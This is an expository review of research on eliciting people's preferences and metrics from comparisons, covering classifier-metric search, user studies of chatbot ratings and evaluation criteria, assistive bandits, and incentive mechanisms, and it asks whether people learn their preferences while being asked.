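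### Drawing out a metric or helping someone form one

An editor may reliably pick the better of two essays without being able to say how much weight she gives to clarity and how much to originality. A researcher might ask her to compare essays in order to work out the weights she already uses. He might also use comparisons to help someone who has no settled weights, such as a new editor, decide what she wants from an essay.

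The researcher needs only the first two premises to draw out weights that the editor already has. If the third is also true and she is still learning what she prefers, her first ten answers and her last ten may reflect different weights. In that case, a program that fits one fixed metric to all her answers will describe neither stage correctly. The third premise is much more useful to a researcher who wants to help the new editor. He shows her essays because they may change or clarify what she wants, and her answers are partly practice.

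*Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes a program that serves both aims. The program learns how a user ranks options, shows her a diagram of what it has learned, and lets her criticize it. In one example, she replies that the purchase price should matter more than the number of persons. She may be correcting the program's mistake about her, or she may have changed her priorities after seeing them laid out for the first time. The program adjusts its model the same way in either case.

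Kanwal and Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* that most approaches to making AI systems do what people want treat preferences as fixed targets, although much evidence suggests that people construct them through interaction, including with the AI systems. Their objection applies to the best-developed method for eliciting a metric.

### Finding a doctor's metric

In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) worked out how to infer a person's metric from pairwise comparisons, in which she sees two examples and says which is better. They cite Samuelson's 1938 article as one inspiration, but note that economists learned preferences from purchases at posted prices, and people don't buy classifiers that way.

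A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, here patients with and without cancer. It can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. A doctor may be sure that a miss is worse without knowing how many times worse.

Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have cancer. Classifier A misses 4 of the cancers and raises 15 false alarms, while classifier B misses 6 and raises 3. A has two fewer misses than B but twelve more false alarms. If the doctor prefers A, she must count a miss as at least as bad as six false alarms, and if she prefers B, she must count it as no worse than six.

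Hiranandani and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a search. Since the number of patients with cancer is fixed, they need only two numbers to describe a classifier's errors: its true positives TP (the cancers it catches) and its true negatives TN (the healthy patients it clears). They can therefore represent each classifier as a point on a graph of TP against TN.

In the simplest case, the doctor's metric is a weighted sum:

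score = m₁TP + m₀TN.

Doubling both weights doesn't change which classifier she prefers, so only their ratio matters. Her metric can therefore be described as a direction on the graph, with an angle θ such that m₁ = cos θ and m₀ = sin θ. At 0 degrees she cares only about catching cancers, and at 90 degrees only about clearing healthy patients. At 45 degrees she cares equally about both, which is the same as counting correct answers. If she counts a miss as seven times as bad as a false alarm, her angle is about 8.1 degrees.

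For each angle there is one best classifier. The researchers first need a model that estimates each patient's probability of cancer. The best classifier then flags every patient whose probability is at least

m₀ / (m₀ + m₁).

The doctor who counts a miss as seven times as bad should flag anyone with at least a 1 in 8 chance of cancer. Someone who wants only to maximize correct answers should flag anyone with at least a 1 in 2 chance. As the angle goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the best classifier goes from flagging everyone to flagging no one. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the doctor's score for these classifiers rises to a single peak at her own angle and then falls. The search looks for that peak:

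1. The program divides the range from 0 to 90 degrees into four equal parts, which gives the angles 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90.
2. It works out the best classifier for each of the five angles.
3. The doctor compares each classifier with the next one, which takes four comparisons.
4. The program keeps the half of the range around her favourite. If that is the classifier for 0 or 22.5 degrees, it keeps 0 to 45. If it is the one for 45, it keeps 22.5 to 67.5, and if it is the one for 67.5 or 90, it keeps 45 to 90.
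5. It repeats these steps on the remaining range.

For the doctor whose angle is 8.1 degrees, the range shrinks to 0–45 degrees and then to 0–22.5. Seven halvings take 28 comparisons and narrow the range from 90 degrees to about 0.7. A range that narrow around 8.1 degrees means she counts a miss as between 6.7 and 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

If she never made a mistake, two comparisons would be enough for each halving. If she prefers the classifier for 22.5 degrees to the one for 45, the peak must be below 45. If she doesn't, comparing 45 with 67.5 shows which of the other two ranges to keep. The extra comparisons can reveal answers that don't fit a single peak.

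Hiranandani and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision they want, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also allow the doctor to answer wrongly when two classifiers are almost equally good by her own metric. The possible error in her weights then grows with the square root of the difference she overlooks, so to halve this part of the error, she would have to notice differences a quarter as large. Near the peak, quite different thresholds give her nearly the same score, so she has trouble telling them apart.

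### How precise the search can be

In the 2018 experiments, Hiranandani and colleagues chose a metric, had a computer rather than doctors answer the questions according to it, and checked whether the search recovered the metric. On artificial data the search worked almost perfectly. On two real data sets they tried 28 metrics, and the table shows how often the search missed the true angle by more than a given amount.

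| Allowed error | MAGIC data, 19,020 records | Breast cancer data, 569 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 degrees | 57% | 79% |
| 2.9 degrees | 14% | 43% |
| 4.6 degrees | 7% | 21% |
| 6.3 degrees | 0% | 7% |

With another setting of the probability model, the search still missed by more than 6.3 degrees for 43 percent of the metrics on the breast cancer data. In a small data set, many nearby thresholds flag the same patients, so the search can get no closer than the nearest available classifier. The seventh halving is therefore more precise than data of this size can support, even if the doctor answers perfectly.

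The search also assumes that there is a metric to find. Hiranandani and colleagues call the doctor's metric "innate" and say that it rests on the known consequences of a wrong diagnosis. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a longer treatment of the method, uses the same word. But the program cuts the range in half after every four answers, whatever they are. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would also finish with a range 0.7 degrees wide. The researchers must ask more questions to find out whether the result describes anything about the doctor.

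### Ten people compare cancer tests

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes what they believed was the first test of the method with people. They recruited ten subjects aged 25 to 28, at least half of whom had no background in health care. In each comparison, subjects saw charts of how two cancer classifiers would perform on 100 patients and clicked on the one they preferred. The program searched for the probability at which each subject would want to flag a patient and stopped when the range was no wider than 5 percentage points, which takes five halvings, or 20 comparisons.

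All ten subjects gave more weight to catching cancers than to clearing healthy patients, from 1.8 to 31 times as much. For six of them the ratio was between 6 and 7. Each subject then compared 15 more pairs, chosen at random, without knowing that the search had finished. The metric inferred for each subject matched her choices 91 percent of the time on average, and for nine of the ten subjects it matched at least 13 of the 15.

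These rates are high, but Ali and colleagues had no baseline to compare them with. Many random pairs may have been easy, because almost anyone who worries more about missed cancers would choose the same classifier. If a single ratio of 6 to 1 had predicted everyone's answers equally well, the search would have added nothing. The extra questions also came directly after the search, so a subject who made up a rule during the first few comparisons, such as always choosing the classifier with fewer missed cancers, would have kept to it and looked as consistent as someone who had held that view for years.

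The follow-up interviews better support the first two premises. Every subject knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier than putting a number on how bad each kind of error was.

The subjects also said that comparing would have been easier with a description of how the errors would affect patients, financially or emotionally. So some of them may have been unsure about a fact, such as what happens to a healthy patient after a false alarm, rather than about their own values. The weights the program inferred would then reflect their guesses about medicine as well as their values, and they might well have answered differently after reading a short explanation of biopsies.

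### Interpretability and diversity

Researchers who want an interpretable model usually optimize something they can count, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a branching series of questions. But Lage and colleagues mention a case where doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones. In simulations on four data sets, they also found that the best model by one count could rank poorly by another. In the same simulations, estimating the right measure from a few data points worked better than calculating the wrong one precisely.

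Lage and colleagues therefore measured interpretability with people. They first trained many models accurate enough to use. They then showed machine-learning researchers a case's feature values and a drawing of a model, and asked what the model would predict. They treated a model as more interpretable the faster people answered. For a neural network, which nobody can follow directly, they drew a small tree that imitated it on cases near the one shown. Because every test required a user study, they used a statistical procedure to pick the next model to test based on earlier results. The results tended to favour different counts on different data sets, which suggests that no single count is right for every task.

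This study supports the first premise but does not rely on the other two. The subjects never said which model they found more interpretable or which they preferred, so they did not need to know. Lage and colleagues wrote down a metric, response time, and needed people only to measure it. They say that researchers could replace it with another task. For example, a model that people can imitate quickly may not be the one that best helps them find its errors.

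Two papers from 2023 apply the approach to diversity. Some algorithms look for a collection of good solutions that differ from each other, so they need a measure of how different two solutions are. One of the papers, *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learns this measure from judgments about examples. In a blind user study, people preferred its images to the best of several from the image generator Stable Diffusion and found them more diverse. When the prompt combined several elements, people also judged its images correct more often. But in the image experiments, the judgments used to learn the measure came from DreamSim, a model that stood in for human judges.

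*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) tests its learned measures against a reference description of how solutions differ, which it treats as the human preference. Algorithms search for solutions using the learned measure, and the researchers use the reference to count how many different solutions the algorithms found. As with induced values, the right answer is known in advance. Such a test can show how well a program recovers a given idea of diversity, but not whether people have a settled idea of it or acquire one by looking at examples.

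### Showing an AI agent what to choose

If people know more about their preferences than they can put into words, a program should predict their choices better from examples of their choices than from their own descriptions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with 267 adults in the United States. Each subject chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose gambles for her. She could see her earlier choices while writing. She then chose from 13 new pairs. One randomly drawn choice, either hers or an AI agent's, determined her payment.

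They gave her first 13 choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and her instructions to another, and had both predict her new choices.

| What the AI model received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI model wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
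| Her 13 choices | 74% |

A subject's choices were better evidence than her instructions, but only by three percentage points. On average, two choices were as good as the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal Allais-type inconsistencies. A standard economic model that estimated each subject's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices was right 75 percent of the time, so the result doesn't depend on a special ability of the AI model to read people.

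Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Their best evidence is that the AI-written descriptions, which were more than six times as long as the subjects' own, worked about as well as the choices. However, the AI model wrote them from the choices, so they show that words can convey the information, not that subjects had it in mind and couldn't express it. When GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions instead, they did no better than the subjects' instructions, though the other main results still held.

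The advantage of showing also varied between people. The choices predicted better for 46 percent of subjects, the instructions for 28 percent, and the rest tied. For subjects without Allais-type inconsistencies, both predicted about equally well. Each such inconsistency reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for the instructions and 2.6 for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects with these inconsistencies have more complicated preferences that are harder to describe. But they score a prediction by whether it matches what the subject later chose, so they also count a rule as inaccurate when she sincerely wants to follow it but fails to. Someone who writes "take the higher average payment" and then avoids a risky gamble may think that her choice was the mistake.

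Subjects were poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one method was better, 56 percent picked it when they had to delegate, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The experiment supports the claim that choices can reveal something people leave out when they describe their preferences. But it provides little evidence on whether people learn their preferences from examples, because every subject had made 13 choices before writing anything. Ellis and Huang could test that by having half the subjects write their instructions before they see any gambles. If those instructions predicted later choices less well than the other half's did, the examples would have helped people either find out what they wanted or remember what to mention.

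### What people say matters in a chatbot's answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied a less artificial task with more possible reasons for a choice. They used PRISM, a public data set from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people from many countries said how important it was to them that a chatbot's answers had each of seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four AI models answered the same question, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

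The survey had never asked about some of the features most closely linked to the ratings. Among answers to the same question, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, and one with more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher. Answers with more refusals or disclaimers scored 2.1 points lower. People also tended to find longer answers more factual and informative. A participant who says she wants facts may therefore be partly rewarding length, even if what she said about her priorities is true.

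Chen and colleagues tested in two ways whether people rewarded the qualities they said they cared about, and the results differed. They first used features that a computer could count, such as numbers and capitalized words for factual answers. People who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to the matching feature. The researchers then used other participants' opinions, checking whether people who valued factual answers, for example, gave higher ratings to the models that others had found factual. They found a clear link, which remained after they accounted for the models' general reputation for quality.

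So part of the apparent gap between what people say and what they reward may come from poor measures rather than poor self-knowledge. The count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to whether readers found an answer factual. This supports the first premise, since even researchers who set out to express "factual and informative" as a formula did not do it well. The better measure also has problems, because it averages many answers from each model, and models that did well on one quality mostly did well on the others.

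People's comments after their conversations were more informative about length. Participants who had more often asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length. This link also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, whereas participants' relative priorities in the survey did not predict the weight they gave to length. We would expect this if examples made people notice a preference they had not thought to mention. But nobody had asked them about length beforehand, and the survey had no slider for it. Someone who complained about a long answer in her second conversation may have disliked long answers for years. The comments are also an incomplete record, because the software that sorted them found only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers.

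A few conversations with a participant did not make her choices much easier to predict. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8 percent of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding weights learned from the participant's other conversations did not improve this figure. Using her written comments raised it by 0.13 percentage points, and using a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11. Participants did differ in stable ways, especially in how much they liked longer answers, but estimates of a person's preferences from two halves of her conversations were almost unrelated.

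That is a much weaker result for showing than Ellis and Huang found. One likely reason is that gambles differ in only a few numbers, so a couple of choices can reveal a lot about someone's attitude to risk. Two answers from a chatbot can differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else, so a preference for one of them is consistent with many metrics. A researcher who asked a few people to compare a few poems would face the same problem.

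The participants were paid crowdworkers who used models from 2023 in short sessions, and much of the analysis was exploratory. Chen and colleagues propose a controlled experiment in which people state both their broad priorities and their concrete preferences, including about length, before they rate anything. If some of them said they didn't care about length and then consistently marked down long answers, they would have failed to state the preference when asked. The researchers would still have to ask again afterwards to find out whether they had learned it.

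## What follows if people learn while being asked

A program that fits one metric to all of a person's answers can choose wrongly for her if she was still learning her preferences while answering.

### Twenty answers from one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer compares news summaries and cares only about brevity and completeness. In her first ten answers, she puts a weight of 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on completeness. In her last ten, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. If both sets of answers are equally informative, a program that pools them will put a weight of about 0.55 on brevity.

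If one summary is better by one unit of brevity and another by one unit of completeness, with weights of w on brevity and 1 − w on completeness, the shorter summary scores higher by w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1.

| Answers used | Weight on brevity | Lead of the shorter summary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 0.7 | 0.4 | Shorter |
| Last ten | 0.4 | −0.2 | More complete |
| All twenty | 0.55 | 0.1 | Shorter |

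The program picks the shorter summary, although the reviewer would now pick the longer one. It will make the same mistake whenever a shorter summary loses between 0.67 and 1.22 units of completeness for each unit of brevity gained.

Allowing for random errors in her answers doesn't help. If all twenty questions had been about this one-for-one trade, she would have picked the shorter summary ten times and the more complete one ten times. A model with random errors would classify her as indifferent, even though she had a clear preference every time and it changed halfway through. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that a person may change her objective while a program is learning it. Programs that learn from comparisons still assume a fixed rule behind a person's choices, and their designers often treat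 a reversed choice as noise.

The program could use only her last ten answers, which would give the right weight here. But it would lose half its data, and it would first have to detect that she had changed, and when.

### When help gets in the way

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a machine could assist someone who is still learning what she likes. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player faces several levers, or arms, each with its own average payout. She doesn't know the averages and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. Her regret is how much less she earns than if she had always pulled the best arm.

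Chan and colleagues put an assistant between the person and the arms. Each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an arm, taking into account the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The assistant sees her request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm it pulled and how much it paid. The assistant doesn't see the payout.

The assistant can therefore judge the arms only by what she asks for. If she already knows which arm is best and just slips now and then, the assistant can pull whichever arm she has requested most, and its total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long they play. Someone who has to learn the payouts can't do as well, because for any strategy she follows, there are payouts for which her expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

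The same assistant can fail a person who is still learning. Suppose a shopper knows one cheese well, and a new cheese is better on average but varies between batches. Her first piece of the new cheese comes from a bad batch, so she asks for the familiar one. An assistant that assumes she already knows her own taste serves it, and once both have settled on it, neither goes back to the new cheese. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck on the worse option forever.

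A better assistant would sometimes serve the cheese she isn't asking for. Chan and colleagues prove that if she most often requests the arm with the highest average reward so far, an assistant can bring the average regret per round down towards zero. The assistant keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the one she has requested most.

They also ran simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, in which each pull scored 1 or 0 points. The table shows the average number of points an assistant added to the total for each of five kinds of simulated learner.

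| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant trained on this kind of learner | Assistant that assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best arm so far, but a random arm one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Keeps an arm after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each arm as often as she thinks it likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out to be very good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
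| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The assistant that assumed the person already knew the best arm left four of the five learners worse off than no assistant, probably because it overrode their experiments. When a learner asks for an unfamiliar arm to see what reward it gives, such an assistant treats the request as a mistake and pulls her usual arm, so she never finds out. An assistant that assumes the wrong way of learning can also do harm. One trained on the fourth kind of learner left the first kind 2.20 points worse off.

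The person who switches after every loss does badly alone because she abandons good arms after one bad result, but she gained the most from help. She asks for the same arm after a 1 and a different one after a 0, so the assistant can infer the last result from her next request. With the assistant, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best player without one. Chan and colleagues found that, across the policies they tested, assistants did better when early requests carried more information about which arm was best. A person who reacts openly to each example may therefore be easier to help than a better learner whose choices reveal less.

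In another version, the assistant decides at the start of each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. When Chan and colleagues trained it on a learner, it first pulled the arms evenly so that she could learn each arm's reward, then let her choose and observed her choices, and finally pulled the arm it estimated to be best. When they trained it on someone who already knew the best arm, it skipped the first step.

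This supports showing the reviewer a range of summaries before relying on her answers. But the learners were simulated, and the model assumes that each arm's average payout is fixed before anyone pulls it. If trying an option changes how much the reviewer likes it, an assistant that chooses her first examples may also influence what she ends up wanting. The simulated learners also received a payout after every pull, but the reviewer only reads summaries, so she may never learn that the ones she marked down would have served her better.

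### Criteria that change with the outputs

There is some direct evidence that people change their standards as they judge. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who had built products with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to set up automatic checks on a model's outputs. The researchers supplied a task in which the model had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

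The practitioners needed criteria to mark the outputs, but marking the outputs also helped them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

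Another participant noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hash sign and listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". The instructions ruled out hashtags, and the participant now had to decide whether that rule also covered the name on its own. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said. A second participant didn't want Nike in the list at all, while a third wanted the name without the sign.

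These changes are of different kinds. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" may have learned about the model's abilities and lowered the standard to match. In the hashtag case, the participant may have had no view about bare names until one appeared. Two people who then formed different views need not have discovered anything they already believed.

One participant twice marked an output as bad, without thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A researcher checking this person's answers for contradictions would therefore find fewer of them. As in the pricing experiments by Ariely and colleagues, consistent answers can make it hard to see where a standard came from.

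Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that existing rules don't answer. Their view is plausible, but a study of nine people in single short sessions can't establish it.

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), separated what people wanted before they saw any outputs from what they wanted afterwards. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such experts' services. Each participant read a request to a language model, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three responses and revised or added criteria. Five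 language models did the same task.

People kept writing criteria at about the same rate after seeing the responses, often because a response had left something out or got something wrong. After a response recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion that the advice should not include them. The language models mostly based their criteria on what the responses already contained. In one case, a model wrote that the response should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted it to leave that term out.

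The experts also picked up standards from the responses. Before reading any, neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. The dietitians' average number of criteria about whether the text was easy to understand rose from 0 to 4.2, while their average for asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. This fall suggests that the responses had drawn their attention elsewhere, but it doesn't mean they had dropped the idea, because the second count covers only criteria they added or revised.

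Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. A dietitian who asks for bullet points after reading a bulleted response may have noticed something that helps patients, or she may just be describing the response she read.

Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the later criteria were better. A researcher could do so by having experts apply the earlier and later criteria to fresh responses from a different model, then comparing the scores with a measure other than the experts' own reactions. For the teachers, that measure could be whether students solved the next problem after reading a hint. The later criteria had improved if they predicted students' success better, but had overfitted if their advantage was limited to responses like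 those the teachers had already seen.

### One metric, two ways of answering

Even if a person's answers change, her metric may not have. She may only have changed how she reads the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed that researchers can bring about such a change deliberately. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

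The researchers taught people a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a red marker. They set these values themselves, so they knew the metric people were supposed to use. People then compared pairs of short stretches of driving.

Two people who agree about what every move, coin and marker is worth can still prefer different paths, because there are two sensible ways to compare them. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the marker. On the first path it makes three moves away from the marker and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. On the second it makes three moves towards the marker, for a total of −3. Someone who counts the points collected so far will prefer the first path. But the highest possible final score is now 39 points on the first path and 44 on the second, so someone who judges the quality of the driving will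 prefer the second.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one method or the other. Displaying the relevant number beside each path worked for both methods, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to calculate it also worked for both, with ten people per group. When the researchers tested the trained people on a different game, only those trained to count points still answered significantly more in line with their training.

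Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect. The researchers asked some people "Which path do you prefer?" and others which path had better immediate outcomes. The second wording moved answers significantly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, though there were only nine people in each group. In a version of the game with an element of chance, another wording moved answers significantly towards a method the researchers were not aiming for.

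The reviewer's change from 0.7 to 0.4 could have a similar cause. Perhaps she first took "better" to mean a better example of a summary, and later took it to mean the summary she would rather have before a meeting. She may have held both views throughout. If so, a researcher who concludes that she has learned to value completeness would be wrong, even though his record of her answers is accurate.

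The form of the question matters as well as its wording. In a paper written in 2022 and published in 2026, Ou and colleagues compared six ways of giving feedback. Their 360 participants guided a program that either summarized news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Some rated one result at a time, some chose between two, and others rated or ranked several. Ou and colleagues recommend asking people to rank several results and indicate how far apart they are, because this conveys more than a choice or a single rating. People took longer over each round when they had more options to judge.

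A better form helps a person express her current view, but it doesn't show whether that view is changing. After four initial rounds, the program in this study also used people's answers to choose what to show them next. The reviewer's early answers would lead such a program to show her more short summaries, so she might see few of the fuller ones that would otherwise have changed her mind.

All six forms let people answer "I don't know". When people gave this answer in comparisons or rankings, the program left out the items they were unsure about instead of ordering them arbitrarily. People who have not yet formed a view can therefore say so, provided they realize they haven't formed one.

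### Paying people to find out first

A researcher could instead try to get people to learn before they answer. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, work out when incentives can achieve this. They consider a planner who wants to know how much people would value an unfamiliar product once they had learned about it. Each person can find out her own value, but doing so takes effort or money, and the planner doesn't know how values vary across the population.

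The usual way to measure what a person would pay for something is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a buyer's version of the random-price procedure that Ariely and colleagues used for unpleasant sounds. A person names the most she would pay, and she buys if a randomly drawn price is no higher. This gives her a reason to report honestly her current estimate of what the item is worth to her, but not always enough reason to improve that estimate.

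Camara and colleagues show that the results can be worse than having no survey. The following story uses the numbers from their example. Half of all consumers would value a product at $1 and the other half at nothing, so the average is $0.50. Finding out for certain would take each of them more than $1 worth of time and trouble, so nobody does. But everyone sees a free demonstration, which is equally likely to be honest or slick. An honest one impresses only the people who would value the product, while a slick one impresses everyone. Consumers can't tell which it is.

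Someone impressed by the demonstration has a 2 in 3 chance of valuing the product, so she reports $0.67. Someone unimpressed reports $0. The average report is $0.67 if the demonstration was slick and $0.33 if it was honest. A planner who knew the odds would have correctly estimated $0.50 without asking anyone. Surveying more people doesn't help, because they all saw the same demonstration and their errors don't cancel.

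Camara and colleagues add a bet in which each person, before naming her own value, predicts the average that the others will report. The planner pays her more the more accurate her prediction is. In the example, the bet gives her a reason to find out what the product is worth to her. If the product impressed her but turns out to be worthless to her, the demonstration must have been slick, so the others' average will be high.

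With a large enough bonus, that clue is worth the effort. As more people find out their own values, the average depends less on the demonstration and the clue becomes less useful, so some people still won't bother. As the bonus grows, fewer people skip the effort and the average report gets closer to $0.50.

Their positive theorem covers a planner who wants to predict one person's value with the smallest squared error, for which the best estimate is the population's average. As the sample and the bonuses grow, the betting mechanism can do as well as if everyone had known her value and reported it honestly. There may be several equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change, and the theorem guarantees this result only in favourable ones. In every equilibrium, the planner does at least as well as if he had known the odds and asked nobody. Camara and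 colleagues prove a similar result for votes, using bets to encourage voters to inform themselves.

Their negative theorem concerns quantities that depend on how widely values are spread, such as the share of people who would pay a given price. No mechanism can guarantee even the lower standard for these quantities in every equilibrium. For example, suppose everyone reports $0.50. The product might be worth exactly that to each person, or it might be worth $1 to half of them and nothing to the rest, with nobody yet knowing which half she is in. The average is the same in both cases, but once people learned their values, nobody would buy at $0.60 in the first case and half would in the second.

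Researchers who collect judgments often need to know about this spread. An average weight of 0.5 on brevity could mean that all readers want a balance, or that half want very short summaries and half want very full ones. In the second case, a balanced summary may please neither half. The theorems are about the value of a product, not weights in a metric, so they don't prove that researchers face the same limit, but the problem is similar.

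The positive result also needs a planner with an unlimited budget and as many participants as he likes. It assumes that each person has a value to find out and can find it out before the survey ends. The bets give her a reason to investigate, but they don't help if she would have to live with the product for a year first, or if her value depends on how she investigates.

### What a researcher can check

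The easiest precaution is to record when a person gave each answer. A researcher can then fit the reviewer's first ten and last ten answers separately and find weights near 0.7 and 0.4 instead of a single weight of 0.55. With only ten answers in each half, both estimates will be rough. The times also can't show why she changed. She may have learned something, grown tired or started to read the question differently. If a program chose her later examples in response to her earlier answers, the change may also come from the examples.

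Repeating some early questions at the end removes that last possibility, since the summaries are the same both times. Psychologists already repeat questions to check whether answers are reliable. The difficulty is to separate a changed view from carelessness. If the reviewer's view is fixed and she makes a mistake one time in ten, she will reverse herself on

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent

of repeated pairs. Out of ten pairs, one or two reversals would be unremarkable, but the probability of six or more is less than 1 in 200. The direction also helps. Careless reversals should go both ways about equally often, whereas the reviewer's would nearly all go from the shorter summary to the more complete one.

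This test can miss a change if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, as the participant who marked outputs for consistency might have done. Leaving a few days between rounds would help. Even a clear one-way shift doesn't show whether she discovered a preference, formed one or reinterpreted the question. Asking her to explain a few reversals might reveal a reinterpretation, since people can often say what they took a question to mean.

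A researcher can't tell from one reviewer whether the order of the examples shaped her view, because she can see them for the first time only once. He can instead give many people the same summaries in random order and check whether those who saw the short ones first end up giving more weight to brevity. Agreement between them would not show that they had the standard beforehand, just as it would not for shoppers who taste the same cheeses in different orders. The researcher must also compare the results for different orders to detect an effect. Only averaging over them, as researchers often do to keep order from biasing other comparisons, would hide it.

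Varied examples at the start let people do some of their learning before their answers count. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first. The opening examples should vary features such as length and style separately. Showing them doesn't detect anything by itself, and it may make a problem harder to see, because if the examples have shaped a person's standard, that person's later answers will look stable.

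Szymanski and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, that experts write down their criteria before they see any output. A researcher can do both by having a reviewer write down what she wants from a summary, then read a varied set and revise her list. Comparing the two versions shows what she added or changed after seeing examples, including things she may have wanted all along but forgotten to mention. To find out whether the changes are improvements, the researcher still needs fresh summaries and some measure of how useful they are, such as whether readers can answer questions about the article after reading them.

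If the reviewer has changed her mind, the researcher has to decide which answers to use. Shankar and colleagues suggest asking people to mark outputs again after they revise their criteria, as teachers do when they change a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays. The reviewer would give ten new answers to replace her early ones, and the program could then fit a weight of 0.4 to all twenty. That weight is right for summaries she will read next week, but it is right for other readers only if she changed her mind because she learned something that also matters to them.
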